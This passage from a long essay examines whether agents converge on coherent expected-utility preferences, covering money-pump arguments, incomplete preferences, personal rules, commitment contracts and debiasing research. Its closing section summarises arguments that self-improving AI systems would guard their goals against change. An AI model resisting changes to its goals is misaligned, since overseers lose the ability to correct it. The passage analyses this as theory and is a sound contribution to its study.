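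One of them works on the cautious person who follows Buchak's rule. She owns a prize of $1 million, and someone is about to draw one of 100 tickets. If the number is 12 or higher, she keeps her prize. If it is 11 or lower, a dealer will offer to exchange the prize for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. That chance scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would accept. She knows this in advance, so waiting for the draw amounts to taking Gamble 2, which scores 0.9901. Before the draw, the dealer offers to stay away for a fee that would reduce the value of her prize to 0.995. She pays it, although she could have kept the whole million by turning down both offers.

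A second money pump exploits people who make the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a woman will hold the bet on red or yellow if a coin lands heads, and the bet on black if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer, for $2, to exchange her bet for one with known odds. She would accept whichever way the coin landed, but her overall chance of winning would still be one half, as the earlier calculation showed. She therefore pays the dealer $1 before the toss not to make the offer.

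Both pumps rely on the assumption that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the person can still get. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this assumption. His resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would later prefer to do something else. The cautious millionaire, for example, plans to refuse the exchange, so when ticket 7 comes up she refuses and keeps her million.

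The economist Mark Machina instead argued that risks a person has run can still matter even if they didn't materialize. In his best-known example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She replies that he has had his chance. On Machina's view, the millionaire can likewise judge the exchange as part of the original 100-ticket gamble, in which it would turn a certainty into a risk. She prefers, all things considered, to keep the million, so unlike McClennen's chooser, she doesn't act against her present preference.

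Gustafsson replies that it is irrational for someone to follow a plan when she would prefer, all things considered, to abandon it. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, he counts this in favor of his argument, since she had to give up her original preferences to avoid a loss. He would also object to Machina's solution, because the tickets that did not come up can no longer affect what she gets, so caring about them is like letting a sunk cost influence her choice.

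This is persuasive if the millionaire cares only about money. It is less persuasive for the mother, because whether she has treated Benjamin fairly depends on the toss he has already lost.

Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the convergence claim does not follow. His argument needs only one possible money pump, and he explicitly does not argue that pumps are likely or that violating the axioms harms people. But the convergence claim depends on agents noticing actual losses. A resolute millionaire still has her million, even if she kept it for bad reasons, so she has no loss to push her to change.

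Gustafsson's argument for continuity is weaker, and he calls it "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who violates this axiom might pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however small. But her money buys a slightly better chance of staying alive, and it isn't obvious that she should regret the purchase.

### Counting regret as part of the outcome

Another defense of the Allais pattern is that it doesn't violate the axioms. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, because the person will blame herself. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. Suppose that just getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1, and $5 million has 2. An expected utility maximizer will then choose Gambles 1 and 4 if getting nothing after giving up the certain million has a utility below −9. That is an enormous amount of regret,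 but for someone who values $5 million at only 1.2, any utility below −1 is enough.

Some people may well feel this way, and for them the description is more accurate than one that mentions only money, but it doesn't help everyone. Ellsberg points out that the possible regrets are identical in his two choices. If the ball is red, someone who bet on black misses out on $100, and so does someone who bet on black or yellow. A person who minded only regret would therefore choose consistently between the bets. To explain the usual answers, we would have to add some other feeling, such as a dislike of not knowing the odds.

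If we may add a feeling to the description of an outcome whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the axioms rule nothing out. Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart excludes some of these additions, because he denies that a rational person may care, for its own sake, about having stuck to a plan or avoided a money pump. As he acknowledges, this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rational choice. Whether the person who dreads regret is coherent then depends on whether her regret is reasonable, which the axioms don't determine.

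### Is there a theorem against incomplete preferences?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems show that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility will follow dominated strategies, meaning ones that leave it worse off in some way and better off in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but they don't show that violating the axioms leads to losses. Dutch book theorems show that people with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these results are about beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

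That leaves money pumps, which depend on disputable assumptions. In the simplest pump against incomplete preferences, someone owns the egg and has no preference between it and the album, so she may swap one for the other. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. But she doesn't have to make either swap, and Thornley suggests a policy that would prevent the loss, which is never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has swapped the egg for the album, she keeps the album. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she never has to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

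Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump in which someone who cannot rely on such a policy has to pay in advance. He admits that his argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans unless they preferred to depart from them. But he sees nothing irrational in departing. He argues, in effect, that once the egg is gone, it gives her no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley can answer that a capable agent only has to be able to follow the policy, and has an obvious reason to do so, even if abandoning it would not be irrational.

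Thornley adds that if the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the other axioms are weakened too, because Gustafsson assumes completeness when he defends them. That is right about the full versions of those axioms. But Gustafsson's money pumps against circular preferences and against the Allais and Ellsberg choices do not depend on completeness, so those departures from expected utility still need a separate defence.

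In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences are harmful even if nobody exploits them. Wentworth had previously defended the opposite view. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

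Suppose that over a year they would turn down 30 trades of the first kind and 60 of the second. If John stops using his veto, and David flips a coin to decide whether to use his, they will swap about 30 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and about 30 anchovy pizzas for pepperoni. They end up with as much anchovy as before, and with 30 pepperoni pizzas in place of 30 mushroom ones, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a person or system with incomplete preferences of this kind has a reason to complete them.

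They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, the argument requires John and David to expect the same offers, and the two plan ahead when they make their agreement but not when they trade. The gain also depends on the veto, which makes them refuse every trade they don't both prefer. Someone who follows Thornley's policy may trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without ever deciding how anchovy compares with the other two.

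Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley by proving that an agent following a policy much like Thornley's will never carry out a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen, even when chance affects the results. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also concludes that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. The example is someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari.

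But an agent that always respects its earlier choices might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, and then the convergence claim would be right about its behaviour. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off toward the water. Petersen also proves limits on how many gaps in an agent's preferences such a policy can close if the agent does not foresee its later choices.

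Following Thornley's policy is much less demanding than working out how every pair of treasures compares. But it protects only people who remember what they have turned down and still follow the policy when the next offer comes.

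## How do people use personal rules to hold themselves to a plan?

Most people find it hard to keep to a policy when a new offer comes, even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Someone who resolves never to drink on weekdays has adopted a personal rule, a policy that governs a class of future choices. Nobody else enforces the rule, and she can drop it at any time. Personal rules are the clearest case of people deliberately making themselves more consistent. Whether they are good evidence that reflective, intelligent people become coherent utility maximizers depends on what kind of consistency they produce.

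### Why the larger reward loses

People often prefer a larger, later reward while it is far off, then switch to a smaller, earlier one as it comes near. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value is inversely related to its delay. In a simple version, value equals the amount divided by one plus the delay in days. (Real people are usually more patient about money than this.)

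Suppose a woman can have $60 on a certain day or $100 the day after. Ten days ahead, the $60 is worth 60/11 = 5.5 to her and the $100 is worth 100/12 = 8.3, so she prefers to wait for the $100. When the day comes, the $60 is worth 60 and the $100 only 100/2 = 50, so she takes the $60.

Her preferences may satisfy every axiom at both times, but she can still lose money because her switch is predictable. If she is initially due to receive the $60, she will pay $1 ten days ahead to exchange it for the $100, and another $1 on the day to switch back.

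A person who discounts rewards by the same proportion for each day of delay never switches like this. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, the person always prefers $60 to $100 a day later, however far off the $60 is. Such a person is very impatient but doesn't need a rule to stick to a plan.

### Choosing five times at once

Ainslie's solution is to bundle choices together. Suppose the woman will face the same choice today and every five days after that, five times in all. These are today's values of all the rewards:

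| | Today | In 5 days | In 10 days | In 15 days | In 20 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 each time | 60.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 82.1 |
| $100 a day later each time | 50.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 83.0 |

If she has to choose one policy for the whole series, she will wait for the larger rewards. Bundling would not help the person who halves values every day, because the $60 would have the higher value by the same ratio in every column.

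But taking $60 today and waiting on the other four occasions is better still, with a value of 93.0. In five days she will be tempted to make the same exception again. She can keep to the rule only if she believes that taking the $60 today will make her less likely to wait later. With four choices to come, waiting today is worthwhile only if taking the $60 would lower her chance of waiting later by at least 91 percentage points. With nine to come, 61 points would be enough.

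Ainslie gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit but craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she has no reason to refuse the cigarette. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Abstaining seems worth the effort only if she believes today's choice might affect what she does later.

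*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello that supports bundling better than it supports this belief about precedents. For each student, the experimenters found a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one, such that the student preferred the larger sum when both were far off but the smaller one when they were near. When students had to settle five such choices at once, 84% switched to the larger, later sums. When they knew the choice would recur but could decide afresh each time, 33% switched. When they were also told that their present choice was the best indication of their future ones, 46% switched, but the difference from 33% could be chance. The sums were also close to each student's tipping point, so some of the 33% might have switched anyway.

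### A lapse as evidence

In Bénabou and Tirole's account, a man doesn't know how strong his will is and learns about it from what he does, so one drink on Saturday makes him expect to drink on Sunday.

In their model, a person faces temptation on two occasions, such as the two days of a weekend. Each morning the man can start drinking or try to stay sober. If he tries, a craving comes in the afternoon, and he can hold out or give in. Here is an example with invented numbers:

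- Drinking from the morning is worth 3, although in the morning it feels like 5.
- Staying sober until the afternoon and then giving in is worth 4.
- Holding out all day is worth 10, minus 4 for the discomfort of the craving.

During the craving, that discomfort feels like 5 if his will is strong and 6.7 if it is weak. Holding out brings 6 more than giving in (10 − 4), so if Saturday were all that mattered, he would hold out with a strong will and give in with a weak one.

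By Sunday he cannot recall how the craving felt, but he can recall what he did. If he gave in, he concludes that his will is weak and that trying again would get him only 4. Drinking at once feels worth 5, so he does that and ends up with 3. Giving in on Saturday therefore loses him another point on Sunday. With this added, holding out on Saturday is worth 7, which is more than 6.7, so he stays sober even if his will is weak.

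The rule works reliably only if he starts out thinking that his will is more likely to be strong than weak. He also has to remember his lapses. If he had an even chance of forgetting Saturday's drink, holding out would be worth only 6.5, and he would give in. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people keep food diaries or put their spending money in labelled envelopes because these methods make a lapse harder to forget, even though they don't prevent it.

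Fear of a bad precedent can also make people too strict. Even a strong-willed person would sometimes do better to give in, for example when a host has cooked a special dessert. He can eat it and keep his confidence if he can later be sure that the occasion was exceptional. Otherwise, he may refuse it just to prove to himself that he has willpower. Bénabou and Tirole think that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be extreme cases of this. On this account, their strictness comes from fear that they lack self-control, though it looks like too much concern for the future.

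Some people take precautions against their own thrift. In experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, about a quarter of subjects chose a prize such as a massage or a gourmet meal when they could have had at least its value in cash. They explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible, like the rent. When the alternative to cash was credit toward groceries, 92% took the cash. These choices fit the model, but Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation makes people keep their rules.

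### Refusing to reopen the question

Some philosophers explain resolutions without relying on fear of a precedent. Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand a desire that the person expects to have later. Temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires, so a man who has resolved not to drink may sincerely conclude, if he reconsiders at the bar, that one drink would be best. Holton therefore thinks that the man should refuse to reconsider, and that refusing takes willpower, which can tire like a muscle.

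Michael Bratman starts from the idea that planning is useful in general, because people who keep reconsidering their plans cannot coordinate their lives. He also argues that if the man at the bar would later regret the drink and be glad to have gone without it, the man has a reason to keep to his plan even though he now prefers to drink.

Ainslie takes Bratman to be saying that people stick to their plans by not reconsidering them. He objects that this cannot explain people who think a temptation over and still refuse it. He also doubts that willpower tires like a muscle, because people who only expect a demanding task show the same drop in self-control as people who have just done one.

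Holton's drinker and Bratman's resemble McClennen's resolute chooser, who carries out a plan although she would now prefer to abandon it. Each man still wants a drink, and he succeeds by not letting that desire determine what he does.

### Bright lines and separate budgets

A rule is easier to keep if it has a bright line, a boundary that leaves no room for argument. "No cigarettes" has a clearer boundary than "eat less," which has no bright line. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, while only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight long term. He attributes the difference to bright lines, though hunger would make dieting harder under any rule.

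The clearest rule may not be the most profitable one. Some New York taxi drivers appear to stop work when they have earned a target amount for the day, although one later study disputes this. Suppose a driver's target is $150. He works five hours on a day when he makes $30 an hour and ten hours on a day when he makes $15 an hour, for a total of $300. If he worked seven and a half hours on both days, he would earn $337.50 for the same 15 hours. But without a target, a tired driver might find it easier to invent reasons to stop on a slow day.

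Household budgets can do just as much harm. Expected utility theory treats money as fungible, meaning that a dollar is worth the same regardless of where it came from or what its owner planned to spend it on. In three studies, Heath and Soll (*Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, 1996) found that people set budgets for categories such as entertainment and count their purchases against them. Because people can't predict every opportunity when they set a budget, someone may turn down a concert they would love even though they have unspent money for clothes.

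Students in Heath and Soll's research said they would pay less for entertainment if they imagined having already bought some that week. According to Bénabou and Tirole, this did not happen if they had lost the same amount to a parking ticket, so feeling poorer was not the reason. It also did not happen if the earlier entertainment had been a gift, so having had enough fun was not the reason either. The effect was larger for purchases typical of the category. But the questions were hypothetical, and the students had little to lose by being rigid.

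In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) looked for the same pattern in 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 American households. Petrol comes in regular, midgrade and premium, and most people who buy the expensive grades don't need them. If all three prices rise by the same amount, a household that has to fill its tank is poorer, so it should react as it would to an equal loss of income.

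A $1 rise in the price of a gallon of petrol costs a typical household about $1,200 a year. Such a rise increased regular petrol's share of petrol purchases by 1.4 percentage points, but differences between richer and poorer households imply that losing $1,000 of income would increase it by less than 0.1 points. In late 2008, as the recession deepened and petrol became cheaper, people switched to higher grades of petrol. The same households did not switch to cheaper milk or orange juice when petrol prices rose.

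This is strong evidence against fungibility, but weaker evidence that drivers were following a budget. Hastings and Shapiro found that a model of category budgeting fitted the purchases best, but models in which high prices draw attention to price, or in which people hate paying more than they expected, fitted almost as well. People also did not reserve the petrol money for petrol. *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices* (Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2023) estimates from the 2014 fall in petrol prices that people spend nearly all of an unexpected and lasting gain.

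Budgets do not always restrain people. *Resisting That Triple-chocolate Cake* (Krishnamurthy and Prokopec, 2010) found that budgets reduced indulgent eating only under certain conditions, such as when people could check their choices against the budget. *When Budgeting Backfires* (Larson and Hamilton, 2012) found that setting a price limit can lead people to spend more, because they then concentrate on quality.

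### Paying for outside help

People who don't trust their own rules can ask someone else to enforce them. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, describes an experiment in which a Philippine bank offered 710 clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount of their choice. The account paid no extra interest, so a person who was not worried about temptation had no reason to want it, yet 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone who received the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, an increase equal to 81% of what clients had saved before the experiment.

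That average includes many failures. Half of those who opened an account never made another deposit, and of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports these figures and a further experiment in the Philippines with a stricter account, in which clients promised to make regular deposits and chose a penalty for missing them. The offer of this account increased average savings by 429 pesos, nearly three times as much as the offer of an account like Ashraf and colleagues', but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid about a day's wages. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them.

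John suspects that many clients knew they had a problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to change their behavior. In a 2016 draft of *When Commitment Fails*, John reports that 80% picked the lowest penalty allowed. People who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

Signing up for a commitment contract may not show that a person wants help with self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym a set number of times in four weeks. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. But between 27% and 34% also accepted $80 on condition that they went *fewer* times than the target.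 About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

Hardly anyone can want to penalize themselves both for going and for staying away. Carrera and colleagues think many members misjudged what the contracts were worth, and found that they had not merely mixed up the contracts or stopped paying attention. By their estimates, contracts to go more left the people who took them worse off on average, by $8 to $19 depending on the target. Yet members did seem to want to change, since they valued each extra visit that an incentive would produce at $1.78 to $3.00 beyond the money it paid. When the researchers told some members how much members tend to overestimate their future visits, those members valued the extra visits more highly but took fewer contracts to go more.

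### One set of preferences or a set of policies?

Ainslie thinks personal rules can bring people quite close to the economists' ideal. Someone may adopt a rule of discounting money at a steady rate, as a banker would, and follow it until it becomes second nature. Doing so helps them compete with other people. But if the rule requires too much patience, they will break it too often to keep believing in it. Also, few of the things that tempt people are as easy to measure as money.

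Outside such cases, I think rules mostly replace maximization with policies. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, two people with the same preferences and the same chance of temptation can settle into different rules, one flexible and the other compulsive, depending on how they interpret their lapses. Ainslie accepts that on his theory, too, we cannot predict what someone will choose from the available rewards alone. We could describe a person who follows such rules as maximizing utility if we counted her trust in herself as an outcome, but that trust depends on which rules she has set and how often she has broken them.

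People who adopt rules have noticed that their preferences conflict and want to do something about it, as the convergence claim predicts. But they can't remove the conflict directly. Ainslie points out that if people could make distant rewards feel larger at will, a child would make a birthday two months away feel only one month away. Rules let people work around the conflict, but they have drawbacks. A woman who gave up drinking to save her Sundays may refuse a glass of champagne at her daughter's wedding. She would enjoy it and would probably stop at one, but afterwards she might not believe that the wedding was her reason for drinking it.

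## How far can people deliberately change how they think and act?

A personal rule can keep someone from drinking without making them want a drink any less. The last step of the convergence argument requires more than this, because an agent must remove any fault it finds in its own dispositions. Researchers have measured how well people can change their personalities, reasoning and habits. Most participants volunteered because they wanted to change, so the results are mainly evidence of what people can do. Few of the studies tested whether people's preferences satisfied the axioms, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well people could repair incoherent preferences.

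### Choosing a new personality

Across many countries, about 60% of young adults want to change their personality, according to *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*. Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires about five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley ran two 16-week experiments. People who began with the goal of increasing a trait tended to report that it had increased and that their daily behaviour had changed to match. They also tested two ways of helping people change, using random assignment. Training people to make specific plans, such as "if a colleague sits next to me at lunch, I will speak first", helped, but the other method had no effect.

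Hudson and colleagues (2018) later let people choose weekly challenges that suited the trait they wanted. Completing challenges predicted change in the trait, but accepting them did not, which suggests that deciding to change is not enough. The challenges may not have caused the change, though, since someone who is already becoming more outgoing will find it easier to talk to strangers.

Without a researcher's help, wanting to change seems to achieve even less. *From Desire to Development?* followed internet users for a year and college students for six months. Their desires mostly did not predict how their traits changed. In the exceptions, people who wanted to become more extraverted, agreeable or conscientious tended to become less so. People also thought they had changed more than their questionnaires showed, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports of change.

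A larger trial also collected reports from friends and relatives. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* describes the design, and Mirjam Stieger and colleagues published the results in 2021. Each of 1,523 adults picked a trait to raise or lower, and an app coached them for three months. People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 70% of the original group, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. Friends and relatives noticed the increases (0.35) but not, reliably, the decreases (0.22).

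The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. But the control group waited only a month before getting the app, so there was no untreated group to compare with after that. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, the changes were largest for anxiety, sociability, productivity and organization, perhaps because people tried harder to change what mattered most to them.

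These effects are about as large as those of professional treatment. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) covered 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. But motivation may not be the main cause. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults* (2025) tested an in-person group programme. Older participants were less keen than younger ones to become extraverted, but their extraversion increased just as much, so meeting regularly in a group may have contributed more than wanting to change.

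### Training people out of their biases

Reasoning is easier to test than personality because many reasoning questions have right answers. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either watch a 30-minute video about biases or play a computer game for about an hour. In one game, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. After each level, players learn how biased their choices were and do practice problems.

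The first experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Among the 243 people who completed the training, the game reduced bias scores by 46% immediately and 35% after two months, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. The second experiment tested 238 people on three other biases, including anchoring. The game reduced their scores by 32% immediately and 24% after three months, compared with 26% and 19% for the video.

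Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, because people did not choose which one they got. Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognizing biases than those who had played the game, yet they showed more bias themselves. Many philosophers in the earlier experiments likewise knew about framing effects and still showed them.

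*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game helped people who didn't know they were being observed. As part of their normal coursework, 290 business students in Paris had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. Two graphs together showed that the engine would almost certainly fail, but a student who looked at only one would see no clear link between temperature and engine failure. Some students had already played the game, and nobody told them it was related to the case.

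The trained students chose to race less often than the untrained ones (59% compared with 72%). The journal's current abstract gives the relative reduction as 19%, though an earlier version gave 29%. Students had picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and scores on a test of reflection. It is unclear how long the benefit lasted. Among the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, and in such a small group the difference from 72% could easily be due to chance.

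*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that tested the effects of training after at least two weeks, and only one of those tested whether people used the training in a realistic task of a different kind. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomized trials with students. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, much smaller than the effects of the games, and every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods.

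### What a semester of practice can do

Longer training can have larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone staying in a failing relationship because of the effort they have already put into it. Students readily agree that this is a bad reason. The class then moved on to harder cases for the rest of the semester. When students broke a rule they had accepted, the teacher reminded them of the easy case, and they usually admitted the mistake.

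Bishop and colleagues tested students by asking them how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). Most of the arguments were bad. The table shows how many points higher the untrained students rated these bad arguments than the trained students did. It covers only the 94 students who took all three tests.

| Rule | Before the class | After the class | 16 months later |
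|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone doesn't show causation | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Ignore sunk costs | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Consider opportunity costs | −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The class did little to change students' use of a fifth rule, about runs of luck, which most already followed. The gains on the other four are among the largest and longest-lasting in research on reducing bias. But only 28 of the trained students took the last test, students had chosen their own classes, and each test had one question per rule. The last test used new questions in the familiar format, so it doesn't show whether students apply the rules to their own relationships or savings.

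Students in the class accepted a rule, saw that they had broken it, and corrected their answers. According to the convergence claim, reflective agents will correct themselves in the same way. But the students needed a teacher to point out the violations, and they practised for months.

### Resolutions and gym visits

*A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,062 Swedish volunteers for a year. In January, 89% of those who replied said they were largely keeping their resolutions. In December, 55% said so, but only 69% of the volunteers replied that month. If everyone who didn't reply had failed, the success rate would be 38%. An earlier study of 200 people found that 77% were keeping their resolutions after a week, 40% after six months and 19% after two years.

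People still seem to do better with a resolution than without one. In an earlier study, 46% of people who had made resolutions reported success after six months, compared with 4% of people who had made none but wanted to change something later. But this may be because people make resolutions when they are ready to change.

Oscarsson and colleagues also randomly assigned people to three levels of support. People with no extra support rated their success at 56% on average. A second group named a friend to help them, received an email of advice and reported their progress every month, and they rated their success at 62%. A third group received all this plus three more emails and instructions for setting specific goals with deadlines, but they rated their success at only 53%. They may really have done worse, or specific goals may have made their failures easier to see. For example, a missed workout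 is easier to recognize as a failure for someone who resolved to exercise twice a week than for someone who resolved to be healthier.

Gym records avoid this problem. Milkman and colleagues (2021) ran a megastudy, a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same measured outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022), with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists from 15 universities designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise. The most effective one offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout and increased weekly visits by 27%. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits while they lasted, but only 8% had a detectable effect after they ended. Most programmes did not create a new habit strong enough to measure, though some smaller effects may have lasted undetected.

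### People who make rationality a project

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit, runs four-day workshops for people who want to think and act more rationally. Its participants should be among the people most willing to change themselves. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) surveyed 196 of them shortly before a workshop and again about a year later, when 135 replied.

| Measure | Change in standard deviations |
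|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (could be chance) |

These figures are all self-reported, and there was no control group. Keys argues that people of this age don't usually improve so much in a year, and that those who answered after 15 months had not improved more than those who answered after six. This makes ordinary personal growth a less likely explanation. But people may have signed up when their lives were going unusually badly and then recovered, although the workshop staff thought participants tended, if anything, to arrive at a high point. The workshop may also have taught people which answers sound good. Keys thinks this is a particular risk for the questions about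 planning for obstacles and about emotions, which produced the two largest effects.

The study provides very little evidence about whether the participants became less biased, so it remains unknown whether the workshops made anyone more coherent. To avoid repeating questions, Keys gave each bias question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. The groups were so small that the tests for anchoring, framing and overconfidence did not detect a clear bias even before the workshop. On a logic puzzle, the share of correct answers rose from 34% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

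### Why people cannot simply rewrite themselves

People cannot inspect most of their dispositions directly. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, explain that people are aware of an intuitive judgment, such as "nuclear power plants feel unsafe", but not of the process that produced it, so they find no signs of bias when they look inward. In a study of 71 analysts and 118 students, how biased people thought they were compared with others was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. A 40-minute training session reduced confirmation bias in both groups, at least immediately, but changes in how biased people thought they were did not match changes in their bias.

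Skills and habits also tend to be tied to particular situations. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who estimate the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. They know how to judge their own uncertainty, but don't do it when the subject changes. Bishop and colleagues think many biases similarly persist because people accept the right rule and use it in easy cases, but don't notice when a harder case calls for it. Someone could therefore sincerely accept an axiom and still break it for years.

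Quick feedback helps people notice, which may be why the game worked better than the video. But people get little quick feedback on many decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or choosing a cancer treatment.

People also have limited time and attention for changing how they think and act. Before the workshop, the participants Keys surveyed heard about a new technique for improving their lives about every six days, tried one every 30 days, and found one that worked every 98 days. A year later they found one that worked every 59 days, although they heard about new techniques no more often. Even these enthusiasts ignored most of the advice they heard. The critical thinking class took a semester to make large improvements on four rules, so someone who can correct a bias may still reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort.

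### Changing the surroundings instead

Changing a person's circumstances is often easier than changing the person. Morewedge and colleagues describe a study in which university staff were 36% more likely to get a flu shot if their employer booked them an appointment they could cancel than if they had to book one themselves. The gym rewards also changed people's circumstances, by giving them more to gain from a visit.

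A better description can remove a mistake in the same way. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons (6.25 − 5), while going from 34 to 50 saves only about 0.9 (2.9 − 2.0), even though the second change sounds like the bigger improvement. People judge such savings better when they see fuel use in gallons per 100 miles. Their choices of car become more consistent, but they may make the same mistake about anything else described in units like miles per gallon. Critics point out that such methods usually help in only one context, whereas the critical thinking class tried to teach students rules they could use anywhere.

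People can also change how they act by rearranging their surroundings. In the earlier study of 200 people, those who kept their resolutions reported doing more to control what they were exposed to. A smoker who throws out her ashtrays and avoids the bar may smoke much less, but she will probably still want a cigarette when a friend lights one.

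## Do people protect their present values or welcome changes in them?

Writers who expect AI systems to become coherent often add that such systems will try to preserve their goals. People cannot edit their goals directly, but they can foresee some changes in what they care about and try to prevent them or bring them about. A smoker who throws out her ashtrays would be glad to lose her craving, but she would probably refuse to lose her concern for her children, even if life might be more peaceful without it.

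### Why an agent might guard its goals

The goal-preservation argument assumes that an agent judges every possible future by its current goals. Suppose a woman cares above all about forests and gives $2,000 a year to protect them. A free pill would make her care about opera instead. If she took it, the forests would lose $60,000 in donations over thirty years. Her future self wouldn't mind, but she cares about forests when she makes the decision, so she refuses.

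*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would then work against its original goal. Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving systems will tend to protect their goals from such changes unless something explicitly counteracts that tendency. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) limits the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, so the woman can happily switch to another forest charity if she learns that it does more good.

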